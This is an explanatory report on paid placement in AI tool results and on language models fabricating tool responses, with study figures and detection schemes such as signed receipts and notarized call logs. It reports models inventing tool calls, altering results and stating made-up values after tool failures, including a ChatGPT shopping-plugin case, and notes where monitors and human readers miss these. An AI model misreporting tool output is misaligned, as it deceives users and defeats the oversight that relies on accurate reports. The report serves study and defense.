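The table shows what companies had said or documented about ads in their AI services, and the date of the evidence. The entries for Copilot, AI Overviews and Claude come from the May survey in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. Goldman (2026) reported Google's position on the Gemini app in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

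| Service | Position on ads | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Paid ads, separate from the response | May 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews | Paid ads in AI search | May 2026 |
| Google's Gemini app | No current plans for ads | January 2026 |
| Claude | No ads | May 2026 |

Companies can change these positions quickly. An article on Schneier on Security notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". It also describes ads in Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus and ad experiments that the AI search company Perplexity began in 2024.

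*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an independent study, examined 7,583 search pages with an AI Overview, the summary that Google writes above its search results. Only 164 of the pages (2.16 percent) carried a sponsored search ad, and none of the ads was inside the overview. Most of the searches were for information or about current trends, so the share would probably be higher for shopping searches.

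### Does anyone sell the choice of tool?

An ad in a tool's results can affect what the user buys, but it doesn't determine which tool handles the request. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Oslo, the model picks FareDesk, and FareDesk lists an airline that pays it a commission. If FareDesk instead paid the platform to send it flight requests, a competing tool such as Kayak would lose the request before either company had returned a fare. The census found only payments for placement within a tool's results.

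An operator who earns commissions has a reason to attract more requests, and the experiments on tool descriptions show that operators can do this by changing the wording, without paying the platform.

OpenAI's newest features would make it natural to charge developers for having their apps chosen. Since OpenAI's developer event in September 2026, ChatGPT has suggested apps during conversations when they might help with a task. Infobae's *OpenAI convierte a ChatGPT en una plataforma para descubrir y usar aplicaciones* (2026) also describes "dots", OpenAI's autonomous agents, which can gather the tools they need from more than 4,000 apps. However, RTTNews' *OpenAI Moves ChatGPT Toward An Alternative To The Traditional App Store* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced no billing or revenue-sharing system like those of app stores.

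OpenAI has commercial ties with some app makers. At the same event, it announced a marketplace where eligible business customers can spend part of what they already pay OpenAI on software from more than 30 partners, including Adobe and Salesforce. Nothing in either report suggests that ChatGPT favors these partners when it chooses a tool.

Sponsored Agents are closer to paid routing, because an advertiser pays for a chance to take over the conversation. But the user can see that it is an ad and has to click it first. If an agent chose a paying company's tool on its own, the user would get no such warning.

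The lack of public evidence that platforms sell tool selection is weak evidence that none of them does, because a private agreement to favor one tool might leave no public trace. The evidence is especially weak for companies whose plans have had less press coverage than OpenAI's.

A platform can also distort a choice without selling placement, by favoring its own services. In June 2017, the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in search by displaying its own comparison-shopping service prominently and demoting rivals. It fined Google €2.42 billion, and the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had closed its own inquiry into search bias in 2013 without bringing a case, because it thought Google could plausibly justify its changes to search as improvements for users.

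Regulators could compare the positions of Google's service and its rivals on the results page. With a language model, the user may see only the answer and the name of one tool. If the model used a competitor's tool, Kayak wouldn't appear at all, and an investigator would need the platform's records to find out whether the model had evaluated it.

### Why disclosure rules fit badly

Disclosure rules generally assume that a person sees an ad and its label together. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires that users be able to tell that something is an ad, who is behind it and why they were shown it. In the United States, the FTC requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that in MCP the label is only text in the model's context, so the user sees it only if the model includes it in its response.

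An operator could therefore label an ad perfectly and the user might still see an ordinary recommendation. Two things have to happen before the user learns about the payment:

P(user is told) = P(tool labels the ad) × P(answer keeps the label, if there is one)

The first probability is 9.3 percent in the census, and nobody has measured the second for ads in MCP results. In the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models that mentioned a sponsored flight disclosed the sponsorship about 35 percent of the time. If that rate applied here, the answer would identify about 33 of every 1,000 ads as sponsored. The real rate could be very different, because the models in those tests had instructions to favor the sponsors.

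It is also unclear who must disclose the commission. The operator knows about it, but the company that runs the chat program controls what appears on the screen and may not know about it. Article 26 applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' information and disseminate it to the public, and it exempts most small companies, so a one-person business running an MCP server might not be covered. US law on deceptive advertising has no comparable size limit, but a regulator would still have to decide whether an operator had done enough by telling the model that something was an ad.

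The requirement to explain why the user is seeing an ad raises another difficulty. On a website, the reason might be a search term the user typed. But a model writes its own requests to tools, and may include the user's location or preferences from earlier in the conversation. An honest explanation would then have to mention details the user never knowingly gave the advertiser.

### Many people miss the ads anyway

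In *GenAI Advertising*, an earlier version of *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice ads that a chatbot works into its answers. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface in which a language model classified each conversation by topic and inferred the user's interests and personality. The software then picked a relevant product at random from a list of ten, and the model mentioned it in the answer.

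Each of the 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabeled ads, or one with ads and a disclosure in a corner of the screen. Even among those shown the disclosure, 49.15 percent noticed no ads. That percentage is consistent with 29 of 59 people, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Participants often noticed the chatbot mention a product but didn't think of it as advertising.

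Study participants found answers with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, they found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that cares about its ratings therefore has a reason to make disclosures easy to miss.

These results apply best to ads that a model includes in its own sentences, as it might after reading an MCP result. ChatGPT shows its ads in a separate box, where they are probably easier to recognize. Very few participants clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about its ads. In ChatGPT, the model can't see an ad that a user asks about unless the user has shared it.

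### A label that doesn't depend on the model

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results carry a separate label for each paid item and that the client, the program through which the user talks to the model, show it regardless of what the model writes. Suppose FareDesk returns several fares, including one from an invented airline, FjordJet, that pays it a commission. The label might read:

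| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sponsored | Yes |
| Advertiser | FjordJet |
| Why it appears | Search for flights to Oslo |
| Commercial relationship | FareDesk earns 5 percent of the fare |
| Link leads to | FjordJet's booking page |

This would solve the most specific problem, since the label would no longer be lost if the model left it out of its answer. Some tools already put similar information in separate data fields. Their ads included an average of 3.00 of the five kinds of information, compared with 1.17 for ads with a marker in the text. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a separate field as both a label and a separation from unpaid results.

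A shared standard also makes sense because operators place many of the ads themselves, and rules that cover only advertising networks would miss those operators. Ordinary ad blockers don't help much either, since EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5 percent of the ad links in the census.

The proposal still relies on operators to declare their ads, and those who omit labels now could leave the new fields blank. They would have a commercial reason to do so. When Allouah and colleagues tested models in an imitation shop, the models were slightly less likely to pick products marked as sponsored. A client could catch some undeclared ads by looking for affiliate codes, which were visible in 41.7 percent of the links. Redirects through the operator's own site are harder to judge, because websites also use them for ordinary purposes such as counting visits.

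If FareDesk returned ten fares and the model recommended one in its own words, the client would also have to show that fare's label beside the recommendation. Labeled results in a panel that users seldom open would meet the standard but inform few people. There is also no item to label when a company pays a tool to leave out a competitor.

The label also wouldn't reveal whether a company had paid to have its tool chosen. If FareDesk paid the platform to receive the request, it could still truthfully mark every fare as unsponsored. To disclose the payment, the harness would have to attach a notice to the call itself, and the company that took the payment would usually control the harness.

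## Why is a made-up tool response hard to detect, and what would expose it?

On June 9, 2023, Iqbal and colleagues enabled two ChatGPT shopping plugins, Uniket and Tira, asked for shoes, and said they had no preference between the plugins. ChatGPT sent a request to each plugin and then listed the same shoes under both names. The Tira links had the shop's web address followed by what looked like a product code, but those pages didn't exist on Tira's site. Tira is a beauty and health shop and very likely doesn't sell shoes.

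Iqbal and colleagues thought ChatGPT had very likely made up Tira's results, but they couldn't rule out a fault in the plugin. If Tira's server had returned shoes by mistake, ChatGPT would have reported them accurately. A copy of the server's response would have shown which had happened, but the researchers had only the conversation.

A fabricated tool response is an answer that the model presents as a tool's output although the tool didn't return it. It is hard to detect because someone has to compare it with what the tool did return, and usually only the platform has both.

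| | User | Tool's owner | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Only what the model puts in a call | Yes |
| Whether the model called the tool | Only if the interface shows calls | Yes | Yes |
| What the tool returned | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| The final answer | Yes | No | Yes |

### What the tool's owner notices

If the model answers in Kayak's name without calling Kayak, the only sign at Kayak's end is fewer requests, which looks the same as lower demand.

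Suppose Kayak normally gets 1,000 requests a day from users who act independently. Chance alone makes the daily count vary by about √1,000, or 32 requests. If the model invents 2 percent of the responses, Kayak loses 20 requests a day, which is within that variation.

Averaging over several days makes a small loss easier to see. If the loss has to be twice the random variation in the average before Kayak takes it seriously, then:

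Days needed = 4 ÷ (share lost² × requests per day)

For Kayak that gives 4 ÷ (0.0004 × 1,000), or 10 days. A small tool with 50 requests a day would need 200 days. Both figures assume demand is otherwise steady and the owner knows its normal level exactly. But a holiday or a rival's advertising campaign can easily change demand by more than 2 percent, and Kayak couldn't identify the cause even from a confirmed drop.

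A user's complaint about a dead link is more specific evidence. Kayak could search its server log for the user's request, but it may not know which request to look for. In 2023, the only user identifiers OpenAI gave plugins lasted at most a day and didn't carry over to another chat session. This protected users' privacy but made complaints harder to trace.

Some developers evidently expected the problem. Iqbal and colleagues found several plugins that told ChatGPT not to make up information, including one called Sakenowa.

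### The trace each error leaves

A model can misreport a tool's result after calling the tool, misreport it without calling the tool, or be misled by an incomplete response, and these errors leave different evidence.

| Error | Platform's record | Tool owner's record |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented call:** the model reports a result without calling the tool | No call | No request |
| **Altered result:** the model calls the tool but changes or adds to what it returned | A call, with a response that doesn't match the answer | A request and the true response |
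| **Partial data:** the tool returns an incomplete result and the model treats it as complete | A call, with a response that matches the answer | A request and an incomplete response |

ChatGPT did send Tira a request, so if it made up the shoes, the Tira case would be an altered result. Tira would have seen normal traffic while its customers got dead links.

An answer built on partial data is the hardest kind to expose from the platform's record because it matches the tool response. Someone has to notice that the response itself was incomplete.

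### How often models invent a call

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured invented calls with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Most of these tools always return the same output for the same input, so Gurram could rerun a call to see what the model should have reported. Gurram replayed 10,396 stored results, and all of them came out the same apart from the run dates in forecasts.

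The share of runs in which a model reported a result when no tool had run ranged from 0 to 42.5 percent across 13 models. The table shows eight of them. A fixed rule produced the figures in the third column, and a language model judge produced those in the last.

| Model | Runs with no tool call | Invented result, by rule | Invented result, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B | 63.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
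| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule rarely flagged runs the judge rated honest, but it missed about a third of those the judge flagged. Gurram therefore treats the rule's figures as lower bounds and the judge's as provisional until people have labeled the runs.

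Most of the missing calls resulted from how the harness handled final answers. A model was supposed to write a call, wait for the result and then answer, but sometimes it wrote the call and a final answer together. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run without making the call, so the user would have received the result that the model predicted. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no call.

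A developer can fix this by making the model stop after it writes a call, or by rejecting any answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run. The interface also affects how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with Gurram's harness but in 93.5 percent through the standard function-calling interface.

Simulated tools probably didn't cause the problem. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, the rate of invented results was 13.8 percent with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones, a difference that chance could explain.

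The study shows that a fault in ordinary software can produce invented tool results on a large scale. It can't provide a rate for ChatGPT or any other current product, because all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier and their rates apply only to this harness.

### Why readers don't catch it

Three people read 100 of Gurram's runs and marked each answer right or wrong. They had a short description of each task, such as a weather analysis for Mumbai, but not the tool's correct output. All three agreed on 91 of the runs.

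Gurram could automatically check 85 of the 100 answers against the tools' true outputs, and the human readers' majority verdict differed from this check on 18. One reviewer examined those 18 and found that the true outputs supported the automatic check in 16 and the readers in none, while two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the model ran no tool but described a plausible result, and the readers accepted it.

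Software that checks only the answer also misses made-up tool responses. On one set of tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent by simple text matching but 5.6 percent by a check against true outputs. Its answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough for a text match.

Language models used as judges missed most of the harm from another kind of error. Gurram changed one detail in a model's first tool call, for example replacing London with Manchester, so that the tool returned a correct answer to the wrong question. This raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4 to 74.5 percent, according to the check against true outputs. Three language-model judges, voting on the same answers without the tools' outputs, found an increase of only 2.5 points, mainly because they had already marked 67.2 percent of the answers wrong in the unaltered runs.

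An earlier version of Gurram's analysis reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 95 percent of these altered calls. But the model had seldom called a tool, so it had almost nothing to reject.

### When the model changes a good result

A model can also call the right tool, get a correct response and still misreport it. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 48,741 answers for testing whether software can detect this, and sorts the errors into four types: contradicting the tool, adding unsupported material, leaving out something the user needed, and referring to an action that no available tool could perform.

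Most of the errors are artificial. In one method, the researchers kept an answer but changed the tool's response so that the two disagreed. They also obtained 9,163 usable answers by having four small open models answer real questions from an existing collection. Other language models identified errors in 2,155 of them.

That would be about 24 percent, but Ivanov and colleagues don't present it as an overall rate. The third model that settled disagreements also reviewed only 15 percent of them. Omissions made up 32.7 percent of the errors and contradictions 14.2 percent. An omission, such as a missing baggage fee, can mislead a user as badly as a false price.

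The researchers then gave detection programs the tool's response together with the answer. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Average over correct answers and three error types | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without special training | 65.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without special training | 64.5 | 54.7 |
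| Kimi 2.6, without special training | 65.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 95.4 | 92.8 |

A small model with suitable training did much better than larger general-purpose ones. But it would probably do worse in real use than its score suggests, because it was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test.

The results also have limited bearing on claims such as "I've booked your flight" when no booking exists. Nearly all the artificial examples of impossible actions originally ended with an offer beginning "Would you like". Ivanov and colleagues reworded these offers, but offering to do something impossible is different from claiming to have done it.

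This kind of detector requires the tool's response, so a platform could run it on every answer, but a user who sees only the answer can't use it.

### When the tool returns too little

When a tool fails, the model should report that it has no result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested whether models do this, using 1,024 requests for a specific value, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply. The tool always returned something unusable. The main results cover the 688 requests that clearly fell within the tool's stated purpose.

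Given ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly 14.1 percent of the time, nearly always by stating a value it didn't have. The outcome depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. The model was never dishonest when the response had an error status, but it was dishonest 45.3 percent of the time when the status was "ok" and the value was blacked out.

These figures include answers that repeated the unusable content, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". A user would notice that such a balance was wrong, so the rate of convincing fabrications is lower than the headline rate, though Sethi and colleagues don't count the two kinds of answer separately.

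Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. The sentence required the model to declare whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. Among the 688 requests, 92 answers improved and one got worse. Ordinary software can read the declaration and warn the user. Tool owners can also help by returning an explicit error when they have no data.

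Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks that needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls. They gave four models real files and databases, caused one of nine kinds of fault, and compared the final answers with the correct ones. The table combines 2,100 runs and shows five of the faults.

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No result claimed |
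|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a file-reading tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The model added up only the numbers the tool returned and reported a total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

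Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a tool's response mattered by producing different failures at the same point in a task. Models presented a wrong answer as fact in 35.2 percent of runs after partial data, 19.8 percent after an empty result and 16.0 percent after a refusal. They seldom questioned partial or garbled data, and in 91 percent of the runs with such faults, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

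The overall rate was 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.7 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 25.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Kaynar and colleagues call all these answers fabrications, but they count any wrong value stated as fact, so some may be ordinary mistakes. That may partly explain why models still gave such answers after a clear refusal, whereas in the simpler lookups by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was never dishonest after an explicit error.

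An instruction never to fabricate, similar to the one in Sakenowa's plugin, lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3 to 13.7 percent. It didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38 to 40 percent. The instruction can't prevent fabrication if the model doesn't detect that rows are missing.

A second program that checked the model's work did better, lowering the overall rate to 10.8 percent. It looked for the answer's main figures in the tools' outputs and recalculated totals, and a stronger language model supervised the run once an error had appeared. But with partial data, the rate was still 32.1 percent. The wrong total matched the rows the tool had returned, and 224 of the 324 partial-data runs had no visible error to trigger the supervisor.

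Neither study tested the leading 2026 models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which may do better.

### How a receipt works

A platform can check its model's answers more reliably if the harness keeps a receipt, a signed record that it called a tool and of what the tool returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that makes a receipt for every call and compares the answer with it. For a flight search, it would work like this:

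1. The model asks for a Kayak search from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 September.
2. The harness sends the request, and Kayak returns three fares, the lowest at €118.
3. The harness writes a receipt with a number, the tool's name, the time, the count of results and key facts such as prices. It also adds a hash, or short fingerprint, of the request and another of the response.
4. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
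5. The model gets Kayak's fares and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and labels each claim with the receipt that supports it, or as its own inference.
6. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

The signature is an HMAC, a code that only someone with the secret key can calculate:

Signature = HMAC(receipt number, tool name, request hash, response hash, time; secret key)

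Suppose the model tells the user that Kayak found five flights, the cheapest at €95, and that FareDesk had nothing cheaper. The model can also write a sentence that looks like a receipt, but it can't produce a valid signature without the key.

| Claim in the answer | What the receipts contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak found five flights | Kayak: three results | Altered result |
| The cheapest costs €95 | Kayak: lowest fare €118 | Altered result |
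| FareDesk had nothing cheaper | No receipt for FareDesk | Invented call |

If the model had correctly reported three flights at €118 or more, the answer would have passed, even if Kayak had found twelve flights but returned only three because of a fault. A receipt proves what the tool returned, so it can't expose an error already in the response.

The formula Basu prints doesn't cover the count of results, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone able to edit stored receipts could therefore change a count of three to five without detection, unless a checker still had the full response and recounted the results.

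### How well the receipts performed

Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared examples in four languages. Two-thirds contained a deliberate error, divided equally among six types.

| Error in the answer | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as the tool's output | 82.3% |
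| Citation of a web page that the model never opened | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the rates for the six types average about 87 percent, even though each type has the same number of examples. The system wrongly flagged 4 percent of the error-free answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response.

The invented calls in this test were unusually easy to find, because Basu created them by inserting the number of a nonexistent call. A real model might write "Kayak shows a fare of €95" without citing a call number, and the checker would then have to detect that the sentence needs a receipt. The models in Basu's experiments followed the labeling instructions about 85 to 92 percent of the time. The system treats unlabeled answers as unsupported, which is cautious but may flag many correct answers.

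False alarms matter more when fabrication is rare. Suppose a model invents a call in 20 of 1,000 answers. At Basu's rates, the system would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 39 of the other 980 answers. About two-thirds of the warnings would be false, and users might learn to ignore all of them.

Checking an answer against a tool's output is also difficult. Gurram tried a simple monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number missing from the tools' outputs. With GPT-4o mini, it withheld 62 answers, but by one measure only 24 percent of them would have been wrong. This was partly because the monitor also reacted to the numbers in lists and dates.

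A platform can find most invented calls in its own system without signatures, by comparing answers with the harness's log. If an answer cites a result from Kayak but the log has no call to Kayak, that is evidence the call was invented. Signatures become useful when somebody might have changed the log, or when an outsider has to rely on it.

Keeping such records creates privacy risks. A log of flight searches, for instance, contains users' travel plans. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content or details that link records to a person, and recommends limiting who can access the logs, what data is collected and how long operators keep it.

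### Why the platform's signature isn't enough

The receipts in Basu's system protect against errors by the model, because the model doesn't have the key used to sign them. But the platform has that key, so it could answer flight requests itself, attribute the answers to Kayak, and write a validly signed receipt for a call it never made.

An HMAC is also awkward for outsiders to check because verifying one takes the same secret key as making one. A platform that gave Kayak the key would also let Kayak forge receipts. Public-key signatures avoid this by using a private key for signing and a public key for checking.

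*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a system that uses public-key signatures and adds each receipt to a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single code. Anyone who has saved that code can detect a later change to an old entry. But if the platform runs the system and holds the private key, it can still sign a receipt that was false from the start.

Commercial services offer less than this. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that Anthropic signs tool calls, but the feature it describes signs blocks of Claude's reasoning, not tools' responses. According to the same paper, Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity without signing each call, and OpenAI checks that a call has the right format, which doesn't prove that the call took place.

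*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello, in which the service that receives a tool call itself signs a record of the call. Figuera compares the service to a notary, who witnesses an event but doesn't work for the person whose actions are in question.

Suppose Kayak adopted Sello. The user's software would give the agent an access token containing the user's public encryption key, and the agent would present this token to Kayak with each call. Kayak would sign and publish a receipt of this form:

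Receipt = Sign(Encrypt(record of the call; user's public key); Kayak's private key)

The receipt would go into a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The user could use the token to find it, check Kayak's signature and decrypt the record. The platform couldn't forge the receipt without Kayak's private key, and other people reading the log couldn't see where the user was flying.

If ChatGPT then reported a Kayak fare and the user found no receipt, that would suggest ChatGPT had invented the call. It would be strong evidence only if Kayak issued a receipt for every call and the user searched the whole log. Figuera treats completeness as a separate problem from forgery, because a valid signature on one receipt can't show whether others are missing.

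Detecting an altered result would take more than Sello's standard record, which contains hashes of the request and response rather than their text. A user who had only the sentence "€95 with Kayak" couldn't compare it with a hash of Kayak's full response. Either the platform would have to hand over the response, or Kayak would have to put the lowest fare in an optional field that Sello provides.

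The system also fails if the tool's owner and the platform cooperate to deceive the user. The larger practical obstacle is that services must choose to issue receipts, and Figuera believes none has a reason to do so today. An owner whose tool loses customers to invented responses would have a reason, but it may be weak as long as the owner can't see the loss.

### Comparing logs and running test requests

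Kayak and the platform could also compare their logs. If users receive 1,000 answers in a day that credit Kayak, and each answer should come from one call, Kayak should have logged 1,000 calls.

| Situation | Answers crediting Kayak | Calls in the platform's log | Requests in Kayak's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses are real | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The model invents 20 calls | 1,000 | 980 | 980 |
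| The platform also forges records of those 20 calls | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |

Kayak couldn't distinguish the loss of 20 requests from ordinary variation. In the third situation, comparing the two logs would reveal the loss at once, because they differ. In the second, the logs agree, and the discrepancy appears only when somebody also counts the answers. An outside auditor would therefore need a sample of conversations as well as the record of calls.

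The counts could differ for innocent reasons. A model can use one search to answer two questions, and a harness may send a request again after a timeout. Giving every call a number that both sides record would make these cases easier to identify.

Kayak could test the platform without its cooperation by using ChatGPT as an ordinary customer. In a test, Kayak has both the answer and its own server's record, so it can make the comparison that normally only the platform can make. If the model invents 2 percent of calls, the probability of finding at least one in n independent test requests is:

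P(at least one) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 149 requests, the probability is about 95 percent. Each request should name Kayak and ask for current fares, so that a legitimate choice of another tool can't explain a missing call. The researchers who tested Uniket and Tira had the customer's half of this evidence, and Tira could have supplied the other half from its server log.
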